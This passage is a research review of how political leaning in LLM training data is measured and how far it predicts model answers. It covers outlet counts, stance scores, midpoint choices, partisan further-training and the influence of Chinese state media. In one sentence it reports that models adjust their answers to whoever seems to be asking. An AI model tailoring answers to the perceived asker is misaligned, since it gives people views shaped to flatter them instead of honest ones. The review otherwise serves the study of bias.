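It is also unclear how independent this count is of the classifier. Ceron and colleagues call it classifier-free, but they mention restricting it to documents that the classifier had labelled left or right, and then give shares of all documents. If they did restrict it, and the classifier tends to miss documents from one side, the outlet count would miss them too, and would be weaker support for the classifier's results.

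### Why the findings seem to conflict

The crawler studies suggest a tilt to the right, while the outlet count shows a large majority from the left. Both can be correct, because permission to crawl a site doesn't determine how much of its text is in a corpus. A robots.txt file doesn't show how many pages a site has, whether Common Crawl visited it, or whether its pages passed the developer's filters. A far-right blog that admits all 27 crawlers and publishes one post a week adds very little text. A large newspaper that blocked them last year may already have hundreds of thousands of articles in the archive.

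Timing explains part of the difference. In September 2022, only about 3 percent of the domains with audience scores blocked Common Crawl, whether their audiences were balanced or partisan. Restrictions on AI crawlers spread after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that websites could block GPTBot. RefinedWeb came out in June 2023, before most of the blocking began. Olmo 3's web text comes from an archive that goes back to 2008, and a new robots.txt file doesn't remove pages already collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 for one educational corpus came from pages that Common Crawl is now blocked from crawling.

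On either of two estimates, blocking would reduce the left's lead among these 94 outlets without reversing it. Among the matched documents, Dolma 3 has 5.5 from left-leaning outlets for every one from a right-leaning outlet. If a corpus with that ratio lost 19.6 percent of the left's text and 4.1 percent of the right's, the ratio would fall to 4.6. If it kept only 40 percent of the left's text and 80 percent of the right's, as PSG Consulting's figures might suggest, the ratio would halve to about 2.7. The real loss of text could be greater than the share of outlets that block, because popular sites block more often. A quarter of the thousand most-visited websites block GPTBot, compared with about a tenth of the top million.

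**The choice of outlets** may explain most of what remains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured the text in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They found almost equal amounts from strongly right-leaning and strongly left-leaning outlets, with slightly more from the right. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the right-leaning share rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent and the left-leaning share from 18.9 to 22.4 percent. These appear to be shares of the text from rated outlets only, since news makes up a much smaller share of the web.

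Ceron and colleagues' list of 94 popular outlets has no neutral category, so a mainstream newspaper that publishes slightly more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones counts fully as left-leaning. A list of thousands that included a neutral category would remove many such newspapers from the comparison and add hundreds of small conservative sites. The same corpus could therefore look heavily left-leaning on one list and evenly split on the other.

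The FineWeb figures suggest that partisan text has become a larger part of what crawlers collect, but it's unclear which side has grown more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report a larger relative increase for the right in their results. In their discussion, which compares the periods before and after 2023, they report a larger increase for the left, at 54.6 percent against 43.5 percent for the right. They also caution that they haven't shown that blocking caused the changes.

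**Licensing** is another source of training text. PSG Consulting counted about a dozen major agreements between AI companies and publishers, covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post* allow OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly blocking others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Because a newspaper can allow OpenAI's crawlers but block Anthropic's, a study of one company's crawler is a poor guide to another company's data. The amount of text licensed is also usually secret, and a licensed archive of ten million articles could outweigh everything a developer collects from small partisan sites.

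A crawler's access to a site is easily confused with a model's training on it. In Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, Jessica González, co-CEO of the media advocacy group Free Press, wrote that PSG Consulting's report showed models "are disproportionately trained on" biased, inaccurate and right-leaning sources. The report's data covers which sites admit crawlers, so it can't show what models were trained on. A conservative who cited Ceron and colleagues' 85 percent figure as proof that training data is overwhelmingly left-wing would make a similar mistake, because that figure describes about 1.3 percent of the documents in Dolma 3.

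One way to resolve the disagreement would be to use a single list of outlets, including a neutral category, and count the tokens from each outlet in every year's crawl and in the finished corpus. Comparing the years would show how the mix changed as more outlets blocked crawlers, and comparing the crawl with the corpus would show how filtering changed it. The developer could then add counts for the licensed text, which outsiders can't count.

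### What outlet ratings miss

An outlet's rating can hide large differences among its pages. Ad Fontes Media's *Fact or Opinion?* notes that article scores can vary quite a bit within one outlet, and uses *The Wall Street Journal* as its example. If a corpus contains 90 neutral news reports and 10 conservative columns from a newspaper rated Right-Center, the outlet method counts 100 right-leaning documents, while an error-free document classifier would count 10. Rating news and opinion separately would help where the web address includes a word such as "opinion", but many sites don't mark the difference. AllSides rates the two separately only in some cases.

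Syndicated articles are a problem because the domain shows who published a copy, not necessarily who wrote it. If a partisan site fills half its pages with news agency reports, all of those reports take on the site's rating. Removing duplicates can make this worse if the partisan site's copy is the one kept. Partisan sites can also go unnoticed. Media Bias/Fact Check has documented more than 1,000 websites from right-leaning networks that often imitate local newspapers. If the ratings table doesn't include these sites, their articles are left out, and a reader who saw their names in a list of domains might well take them for ordinary local news.

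Most political text doesn't come from a rated outlet. The classifier labelled 6.0 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 left or right, but only 1.3 percent of its documents came from the 94 outlets. Even if all of those were partisan, nearly four-fifths of the partisan documents would have come from somewhere else. In Dolmino 3, that share would be more than 97 percent. Much of the partisan text from outside the 94 outlets is probably on blogs, campaign sites, forums and smaller news sites.

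A longer list would cover more of the news, but not the whole web. Media Bias/Fact Check has ratings for 9,850 active sources, while the corpus Wettig and colleagues examined has about 14.7 million domains. A single rating doesn't suit a forum, because one domain may host socialists, libertarians and people who don't discuss politics. Books and licensed archives may have no web address. The Pile and the two post-training sets also lack web addresses, so the outlet method can't check the largest imbalance Ceron and colleagues found, which was in Olmo 3's example answers.

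## Measuring economic stance and choosing a midpoint

Classifying documents and looking up outlets both place text on a single left-right line, which is a poor guide to economic stance. A libertarian magazine may argue for lower taxes and fewer business regulations, and also for legal cannabis and same-sex marriage. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), suppose its economic articles average +0.8 and its social ones −0.8. If it publishes equal numbers of each, its overall score is 0, the same as that of a magazine that takes the middle position on everything. Media Bias/Fact Check's formula would also cancel the two, because it gives economic and social positions equal weight. Haider et al. (2026) make a related criticism of AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, whose fixed, one-dimensional ratings don't show how a publisher's slant varies by topic.

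The same thing can happen in a whole corpus. Suppose a third of its partisan documents are about economics and split evenly between left and right, while the rest are about social and other questions and lean left by three to one. The overall left-to-right ratio is then 2. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was trained on twice as much text for higher taxes as against them, although the economic text was balanced.

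### Counting support and opposition

Ceron and colleagues also sorted documents by their stance on eight policies, three of which are economic. The policy names follow European usage, in which "liberal" economics means free markets.

| Policy | What a supporter wants |
|---|---|
| Liberal economic policy | Free markets, deregulation, privatisation, competition |
| Restrictive financial policy | Budget cuts, debt reduction, restraint in spending |
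| Expanded social welfare state | Public healthcare, unemployment insurance, pensions, benefits |

For each policy, the researchers count the documents that support it and the documents that oppose it:

*Stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)*

The stance is +1 if every document that takes a side supports liberal (free-market) economic policy, −1 if every one opposes it, and 0 if they split evenly. In the older Dolma corpus, 681 documents support the policy and 2,134 oppose it, about three against for each one in favour. The stance is therefore (681 − 2,134) ÷ 2,815, or −0.52.

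The column with these counts is headed "Dolma2", so they describe Olmo 2's pretraining data, not the Dolma 3 corpus behind the ratio of 1.77. Supporting documents come first in each pair of columns. If the order were reversed, most of the corpus's partisan text would oppose environmental protection and gender equality, which would contradict the study's other results.

The next table applies the formula to the counts for all six datasets, with one social policy for comparison. "Liberal society" covers civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and gay and transgender rights.

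| Dataset | Liberal economic policy | Restrictive financial policy | Expanded welfare state | Liberal society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (Olmo 2, pretraining) | −0.52 | −0.56 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Dolmino (Olmo 2, second run) | −0.41 | −0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| RefinedWeb | −0.49 | −0.41 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| The Pile | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Example answers (Olmo 2) | −0.42 | −0.53 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
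| Preference data (Olmo 2) | −0.55 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

By this measure, the economic text leans left in every dataset. In Dolma, it leans nearly as far left as the text on social questions. The example answers are almost unanimous on social questions but not on free markets. Only 152 of them take a side on liberal economic policy, so sampling error alone gives their score a margin of about ±0.14, compared with ±0.03 for Dolma.

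The scores don't measure how much economic text a corpus contains. A corpus with one document for free markets and three against gets −0.5, and so does a corpus with a million for and three million against. The scores also exclude documents that discuss an economic policy without taking a side. Ceron and colleagues' latest instructions have the classifier record whether a document discusses each issue, so a developer using them could easily also publish how many documents discuss each one.

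Deciding which positions count as left can also be difficult. Opposing budget cuts usually suggests a left-leaning writer, but some people on the left want higher taxes to reduce a deficit, and some on the right would rather cut taxes and accept the debt. The minimum wage isn't in any of the three short definitions, so a classifier might label a call to raise it as opposition to deregulation, support for the welfare state, or neither.

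### How far people agree on economic stance

Economic positions are also harder for people to identify. The two people who marked the 200 Dolma documents had a kappa of 0.70 on liberal economic policy and 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, compared with 0.89 on environmental protection. Kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

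The correction for chance matters because most documents take no position on any given policy. Suppose each annotator labels 80 percent of the documents neutral, 10 percent supportive and 10 percent opposed, which is close to the real proportions. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 66 percent of the time. A kappa of 0.89 would then mean that the annotators disagreed on about 7 of the 200 documents, 0.70 on about 20, and 0.48 on about 35. Thirty-five disagreements is a lot when each annotator would have found a stance in only about 40 documents. The score of −0.56 for restrictive financial policy therefore deserves less trust than the figures for the environment.

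Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. In the study's earlier version, two master's students had a kappa of only 0.39 on liberal economic policy, the lowest of the eight. The later figure of 0.70 comes from a master's student and one of the researchers, who has long studied political leaning. Experience may have made the labels more accurate, or the two may have shared an idea of what free-market writing looks like. Having a free-market economist and a trade unionist label the same documents would be a harder test.

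The difficulty remains even when the text is a single sentence. The makers of the Political Compass Test don't publish how agreeing with each of its short propositions affects the economic and social scores. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), people and three language models judged which way each proposition points on each axis. The models disagreed with one another in only 5 of 120 judgements. But agreement between the models and people was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, which is only a little above the usual threshold of 0.67 for acceptable agreement.

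### A corpus with balanced economics

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by Jaebeom You and three colleagues in South Korea, reached a different result for the C4 corpus, which Google used to train several earlier models. The study examined 15 political topics and found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, abortion, and gay and transgender rights, but a relatively even balance on economic ones.

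*Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, gives results by topic, though it is a secondhand account and needs some caution. It reports a left lean on 73 percent of the topics, which would be 11 of the 15. Text about the free market leaned right and supported it. Text about tax increases leaned slightly right but was neutral on them, and text about increasing trade supported it without leaning either way.

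The method asks language models to judge each document while playing several imagined people, or personas, with different politics. ChatGPT and Claude did the annotation, according to the notes on the study's code that You, Lee and colleagues (2026) published as *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*. OwnYourAI describes four personas, made by combining left or right with support for or opposition to the policy. Each persona gave a document one score for its leaning and another for its stance. For an editorial on tax reform, they gave these scores:

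| Persona | Leaning (negative is left) | Stance on tax increases |
|---|---|---|
| Left, opposes increases | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Left, supports increases | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Right, opposes increases | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Right, supports increases | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both personas that oppose tax increases read the editorial as an argument against such increases. The right-wing supporter read its criticism of tax loopholes as an argument for reform. A simple average gives a leaning of 0.28 and a stance of −0.28, which looks like mild opposition but hides the personas' disagreement about what the editorial meant. Publishing the spread of the scores alongside the average would show readers which topics have scores that depend most on who is judging.

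Playing a persona may also make a model worse at the task. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how well models identify a text's attitude to a topic, with and without a political persona. Average accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with a left-wing persona, 11 with a right-wing one and 12 with a libertarian one. Using personas from both sides might balance their biases, but it would not restore the lost accuracy.

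*From Data to Model in Bias* uses equivalence tests because, in a large sample, an ordinary significance test can detect a lean too small to matter. An equivalence test sets a band around zero, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and checks whether the true average very probably lies inside it. A topic that passes has evidence of balance, not merely a lack of evidence of bias, though researchers still have to choose the width of the band. The paper also corrects for running many tests at once.

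### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement could come from the corpora, the topics or the definitions. The corpora are probably not the main reason. C4 comes from Common Crawl, as does much of the text in Dolma and RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of stances in the four pretraining corpora they compared, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight policies. Correlation doesn't measure levels, but the levels on liberal economic policy are also close, from −0.41 to −0.52. C4 would have to be an unusual sample of the web to score as pro-free-market on the same measure.

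The choice of topics explains a little more of the difference. You and colleagues counted trade as an economic topic, whereas Ceron and colleagues put it under foreign policy. Tax increases have no direct counterpart among the eight policies. But the free market appears in both studies with a similar description, and the results still point in opposite directions.

The studies probably differ most in how they find and define economic text. *From Data to Model in Bias* collected documents with keywords and search queries for each topic. People who write about "the free market" by name may mostly support it. A campaigner against privatised water companies may never use the phrase, so a search for it would miss her article. Ceron and colleagues drew documents at random and counted any that clearly implied a position, so they could count hers as opposition. Keyword searches measure how people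 discuss an economic idea, while random sampling measures how often a corpus contains arguments on either side of it.

Averaging over personas could also push economic scores towards zero if the personas disagree more about economics than about gay rights. Researchers could settle most of this by applying both sets of definitions to a few thousand C4 documents. Until someone does, the finding that economic text leans left is less secure than the finding that social text leans left, which both studies support.

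### Telling a finding from a stance

A paper on the minimum wage can show another weakness in these counts. Suppose economists compare two neighbouring counties after one raises its minimum wage from $12 to $15. They find that pay for the lowest-paid workers rose by 9 percent and teenage employment fell by 2 percent, and they make no policy recommendation.

A method based on vocabulary would probably place the paper on the left. Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in the US Congress use much more than Republicans, and 1,000 with the reverse pattern. "Minimum wage" is a Democratic term, so the paper would look Democratic, but so might a column demanding its abolition. "Tax increases" is a Republican term, even in an article that calls for them. These mistakes matter less in large collections. Across a million articles from 48 news outlets, Rozado found a correlation of 0.80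 between an outlet's use of partisan terms and its AllSides rating. The method is therefore better suited to measuring an outlet's general leaning than one document's stance on an economic policy.

Ceron and colleagues instruct their classifier to label a text as support or opposition only when it states or strongly implies a position. The paper would be neutral under that rule, but small changes would make it harder to classify. "Teenage employment fell by only 2 percent" implies that the loss is small. "The increase destroyed teenage jobs" reports the same result in an opponent's words. A newsletter that reports only the effect on pay or only the effect on jobs also suggests a stance, even though it states only a finding.

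The same problem affects the total. Economists have reasons to expect a higher minimum wage either to reduce employment, by making workers more expensive, or to raise it, by attracting more people into work. If a corpus contains 30 sound studies and 20 of them find job losses, the imbalance may reflect the evidence, or it may reflect which studies journals publish or websites copy. A developer who removed ten of the 20 to reach an even count would discard sound research.

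A developer could label each document with both the effect it reports and the policy it recommends. An uneven count of recommendations would be evidence of slanted argument, but if the reported effects were uneven, the developer would have reason to look at the research itself.

### Four possible midpoints

Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide what balance to compare a corpus with before judging whether it leans. Suppose 1,000 documents take a side on a proposed minimum-wage increase, 600 in favour and 400 against. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

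| Midpoint | Share in favour at the midpoint | Where the corpus falls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of documents | 50% | Left of it |
| Halfway between the two main parties | 55% | Left of it |
| A panel of experts | 60% | On it |
| Public opinion | 67% | Right of it |

In the second row, 90 percent of one party's statements and 20 percent of the other's support the increase, so the midpoint is 55 percent. A critic from the right could cite correct figures from the first row to call this corpus biased, and a critic from the left could do the same with the last row.

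A stance of 0 and a left-to-right ratio of 1 both use **equal numbers of documents** as the midpoint. This midpoint needs no outside data, so anyone with the labels can check it. But it gives a view that few people hold as much text as a popular one, and the result depends on the proposal. Writers who split evenly over a $20 minimum wage might mostly support a $15 one, and the method has no rule for choosing which proposal to use.

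**Public opinion** has democratic appeal as a midpoint, and it prevents a small faction from claiming half the text. However, poll answers change with the wording and the year, while a corpus may contain decades of writing. A majority can also be wrong about a factual question, such as how a wage increase affected employment. Matching the text to public opinion would also leave little room for minority arguments, even good ones.

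The positions of political parties are easier to document, since parties publish manifestos and their members vote. But a midpoint between parties moves whenever one of them changes its position. If the party that opposes the increase no longer supported it in any of its statements, the midpoint in the example would fall from 55 to 45 percent. The corpus would then appear to have moved further left, even though neither its text nor voters' opinions had changed.

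**Expert opinion** can mean economists' judgments about a policy or political scientists' judgments about where a position falls on a scale. Economists can judge what a minimum wage does to jobs, but whether to raise it also depends on how much weight to give higher pay for many workers against lost work for a few, and economists have no special authority on that. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, for example, asks political scientists to place European parties on economic and social questions separately. Their knowledge helps with unfamiliar parties, but they have political views of their own.

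*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a different standard for chatbots' answers. An answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side consider it a fair representation of their view, and the approval rate is the same on every side. Small groups count as much as large ones, so the result may differ from a midpoint based on public opinion. Approval could still be low, because people tend to see even careful coverage of a bitter dispute as biased.

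This would be awkward to apply to training data because nobody can read a whole corpus before approving it. Developers could instead show people from each side a random sample of the corpus's documents on the minimum wage, or a summary of the arguments in those documents. They would also have to decide who the sides are. Stray notes that the sides change with the issue and that someone must decide which positions are significant enough to include. For example, keeping the current minimum wage is one end of a debate with people who want to raise it, but it becomes the middle position if people who want to abolish the minimum wage are included.

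### American parties and European politics

A midpoint taken from American parties can give the wrong result in Europe. Suppose a scale of economic policy runs from 0, where the state runs the economy, to 10, where it leaves everything to the market. If the two American parties are at 4 and 8, their midpoint is 6. If the main parties in a European country are at 2, 4 and 6, their midpoint is 4. An article at 5 would then be left of centre in America but right of centre in the European country.

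This affects the published counts because Ceron and colleagues' labelling instructions define left as favouring Democratic or progressive viewpoints and right as favouring Republican or conservative ones. The instructions list support for social programmes and regulation as signs of the left. British Conservatives support tax-funded healthcare through the National Health Service, so the classifier might label a Conservative politician's article defending it as left-leaning. That label would be correct under the instructions but strange to a British reader.

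Moving the midpoint doesn't always solve this, because some parties don't fit the American combination of views. Poland's Law and Justice party introduced a generous child benefit and favours strict limits on abortion. An article supporting both policies is left of centre on welfare and right of centre on social questions, wherever the midpoint of a single left-right scale is set. Separate economic and social scores would at least record both positions.

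Rozado warns that his American standpoint may not suit other parts of the world. Ceron and colleagues use a second measure for the models' answers, a set of 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. The same policy label can cover different subjects in these statements and in the training documents. Under "open foreign policy", the statements mostly concern the European Union, while the researchers found that the training documents were more often about topics like the war in Ukraine, American trade policy and Guantanamo Bay.

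A developer could let readers choose their own midpoints by publishing the supporting, opposing and neutral document counts for each policy, along with the definitions and the countries the documents concern. A Swedish newspaper could then compare the counts with Swedish parties' positions, and an American campaign group could compare the same counts with a poll of Americans.

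## How far the leaning of the data predicts the model's answers

Publishing the leaning of a chatbot's training data would help users understand the chatbot only if the data affects its answers. Several researchers have compared the leaning of the data with that of the answers, and a few have changed the data and measured how the answers moved. These experiments are better evidence than the comparisons, though the comparisons produce more impressive numbers.

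### Correlations across eight policies

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares models' answers with their training data on the eight policies for which the researchers had counted supporting and opposing documents. They tested the models on the 239 voting-advice statements. One proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state. The researchers worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They scored each model's stance on a policy from −1 to 1, the same scale they used for the data.

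Each model then has eight scores, and so does its training data. Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

*r = Σ(d − d̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]*

Here *d* is the data's stance on a policy, *m* is the model's stance, and *d̄* and *m̄* are the averages over the eight policies. *r* is 1 if the two sets of scores fall on a straight rising line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

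| Model | Training data | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, finished model | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
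| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. These figures can't support the conclusion that training data explains about three-quarters of a model's politics, even though 0.88 squared is 0.77. Each correlation is based on only eight policies, which is why the interval for Falcon 2 runs from a moderate relationship to a nearly perfect one. Five of the seven rows describe the same model family. Pythia's result is compatible with no relationship, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

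A bigger problem is that a shared left lean is enough to produce a high correlation. The study codes support for four of the policies as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing. On balance, every dataset supports the left-wing policies and opposes the right-wing ones. A hypothetical model with a stance of 0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would have learned nothing from the data, yet the study's published counts give it a correlation of 0.93 with the older Dolma corpus and 0.90 with The Pile. A correlation of about 0.9 therefore shows little more than that the data and the model both lean left.

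A match on individual policies would be more convincing. There is one on law and order, where both the pretraining corpora and most of the models show only a weak position. But Olmo 3's preference data shows a significantly stronger position on law and order, and the position in the model's answers stayed weak after training on that data. This isn't a clean test, because preference data includes rejected answers as well as preferred ones.

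The corpora are also too similar for the study to tell whose data a model learned from. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb's correlation with The Pile is 0.997. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is *a*, and that corpus's correlation with a rival corpus is *b*, then the model's correlation with the rival corpus must lie in this range:

*ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]*

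For Falcon 2, *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.997, so its correlation with The Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Pythia's training data was The Pile and Falcon 2's was RefinedWeb, yet Falcon 2's answers match The Pile better than Pythia's do. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal", and correlations with corpora this similar could hardly show causation.

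In the study, Olmo 3's base model already leans the same way as the finished model, which suggests that post-training did not create the whole lean. The correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 after training on the example answers, well within the margin of error. Rozado's orientation tests placed base models near the centre, but he ran far fewer prompts and many of the replies were invalid. The base models in the newer study also gave unclear results. Olmo 3's had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four. Olmo 3's base model had also already been trained on some chatbot-written text, during the shorter training run that follows the main one.

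### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

A larger set of topics gives a more reliable correlation. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. For example, 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic.

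The researchers asked eight models each question 30 times. They searched five public corpora for documents about each case, using keywords and the names of the parties. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5. On a sample of documents, Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's.

Two early Olmo models, which Ai2 trained on Dolma, correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. Both were significantly closer to Dolma than to the surveyed groups, and so was OpenAI's GPT-4o. This comparison is more informative than the correlations alone because, if a shared left lean were the whole explanation, the models should have matched Democrats about as well as they matched the documents.

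The pattern didn't hold for all eight models. The larger Llama 3 model had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public corpus similar to its own training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two older models, T0 and BLOOMZ, had no significant correlation with Dolma, RedPajama or a third corpus, OSCAR. The other six models did, regardless of which data their developers had used. GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data. Its correlation with Dolma could mean that the two drew on similar web pages, but it can't show that GPT-4o got its political leaning from Dolma.

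The search found only 57 documents in Dolma for the case with the fewest, and Llama's leanings may have affected its ratings. Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation with post-training data. But only 15 of the cases had any relevant documents in Olmo's example answers, and only 10 had any in its preference data, so that result is weak evidence about whether post-training matters.

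### Further training on partisan text

To find out whether data causes a lean, researchers have to change the data while keeping everything else the same. Training a large model from scratch several times is expensive, so they usually take an existing model and train it further on selected text.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) assembled six collections of similar size. Three were of news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning), and three were of posts from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). They trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on each collection separately and gave each copy the Political Compass Test.

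The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, from moderately conservative to moderately liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. On the economic scale, news moved it by 0.90 and Reddit posts by 0.61. Training on more partisan text, or on the same text more times, didn't push the model to the extremes, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

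The data's lean also affected tasks that don't call for a political opinion. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech. The version previously trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 percent on hate speech against Black people, and the version previously trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 percent. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored lower, at 86.2 percent to 86.9 percent. These gaps are small, but a political questionnaire would not detect them.

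RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than holding a conversation, so the researchers inferred its political positions from whether it completed "I … with this statement" with words like "agree" or "disagree". The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but it's a poor guide to how large the shift would be in a model hundreds of times larger.

### State media in Chinese-language training data

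In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how one kind of political text in a real corpus affects a model's answers. They started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl.

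The researchers split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and compared documents using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when their sequences are identical. They set a low cut-off of 0.2 for a match because CulturaX pages also contain advertisements and other extra text. One human reader judged that 86 percent of the pairs just above the cut-off involved copying, and another judged that 95 percent did.

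More than 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher for the subjects the government cares about most, ranging from 3.3 to 24 percent among documents that mention various political leaders and institutions. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on government-scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages that didn't match state media. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English and asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political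 system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer from a copy that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China's government. If the further training had no effect, the further-trained copy's answer should be chosen about half the time.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of text also moved it in that direction, but less. The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", show how much the content could change:

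| Further training (64,000 documents) | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid system |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. Every copy had the same post-training, so it can't explain the differences between them. It also didn't erase what they had learned.

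The 80 percent figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A slight but consistent change of tone would score as highly as a reversal.

The extra training also differed from normal training. Scripted articles made up all of its text, compared with 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. They came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and the model had seen little other Chinese text to counter them. But CulturaX contains 3.1 million scripted documents, nearly 500 times the 6,400 that shifted Llama 2's answers. It's unclear whether the share or the number matters more, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effects.

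### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared its answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Companies normally use one model for all languages, but a question in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text. The researchers translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

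The researchers then tested 37 countries that each have at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. Compared with answers in English, answers in a country's own language were more favourable to its government the less free its press was. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, so the pattern hasn't disappeared in newer models.

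A language gap could have other causes. An earlier experiment with American questions showed that models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, and a question in Chinese suggests a Chinese reader. Post-training that relies mostly on English examples might also work less well in other languages. But neither explanation would obviously produce a gap that grows as press freedom falls. Together with the training experiment, this pattern makes it likely that state media affects commercial models through their training data.

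The implications for American politics are less clear. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text in the training data. American writing on the minimum wage is the opposite, because unions, businesses, economists and columnists all write about it in English, in many different ways. A surplus of left-leaning documents could still move a model, but the Chinese results can't show by how much.

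### What post-training changes

Models trained on similar data often give different answers, so the data can't be the only influence. In the *Washington Post*'s 2026 test, Gemini usually gave both sides, while GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments. Google and OpenAI keep their training mixtures secret, so the mixtures could be very different. But the public corpora that researchers have examined express very similar stances, and ordinary web pages rarely set out both sides of an argument in 30 words. Gemini's two-sided answers more likely come from post-training or from Google's standing instructions.

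Arya, Gab's supposedly conservative model, is evidence to the contrary, because half of its answers still gave only left-leaning arguments. Whatever Gab did apparently didn't remove a lean that the model had learned earlier.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for both effects inside a model by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta released after post-training. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, she found a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. When one tweet from each party is compared, their positions along this direction correctly show which is Republican about 93 percent of the time. She then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each sentence fell along that direction.

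The base model's completions leaned right on some topics and left on others. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The finished model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments for and against abortion access. The range of its internal scores was less than a quarter of the base model's.

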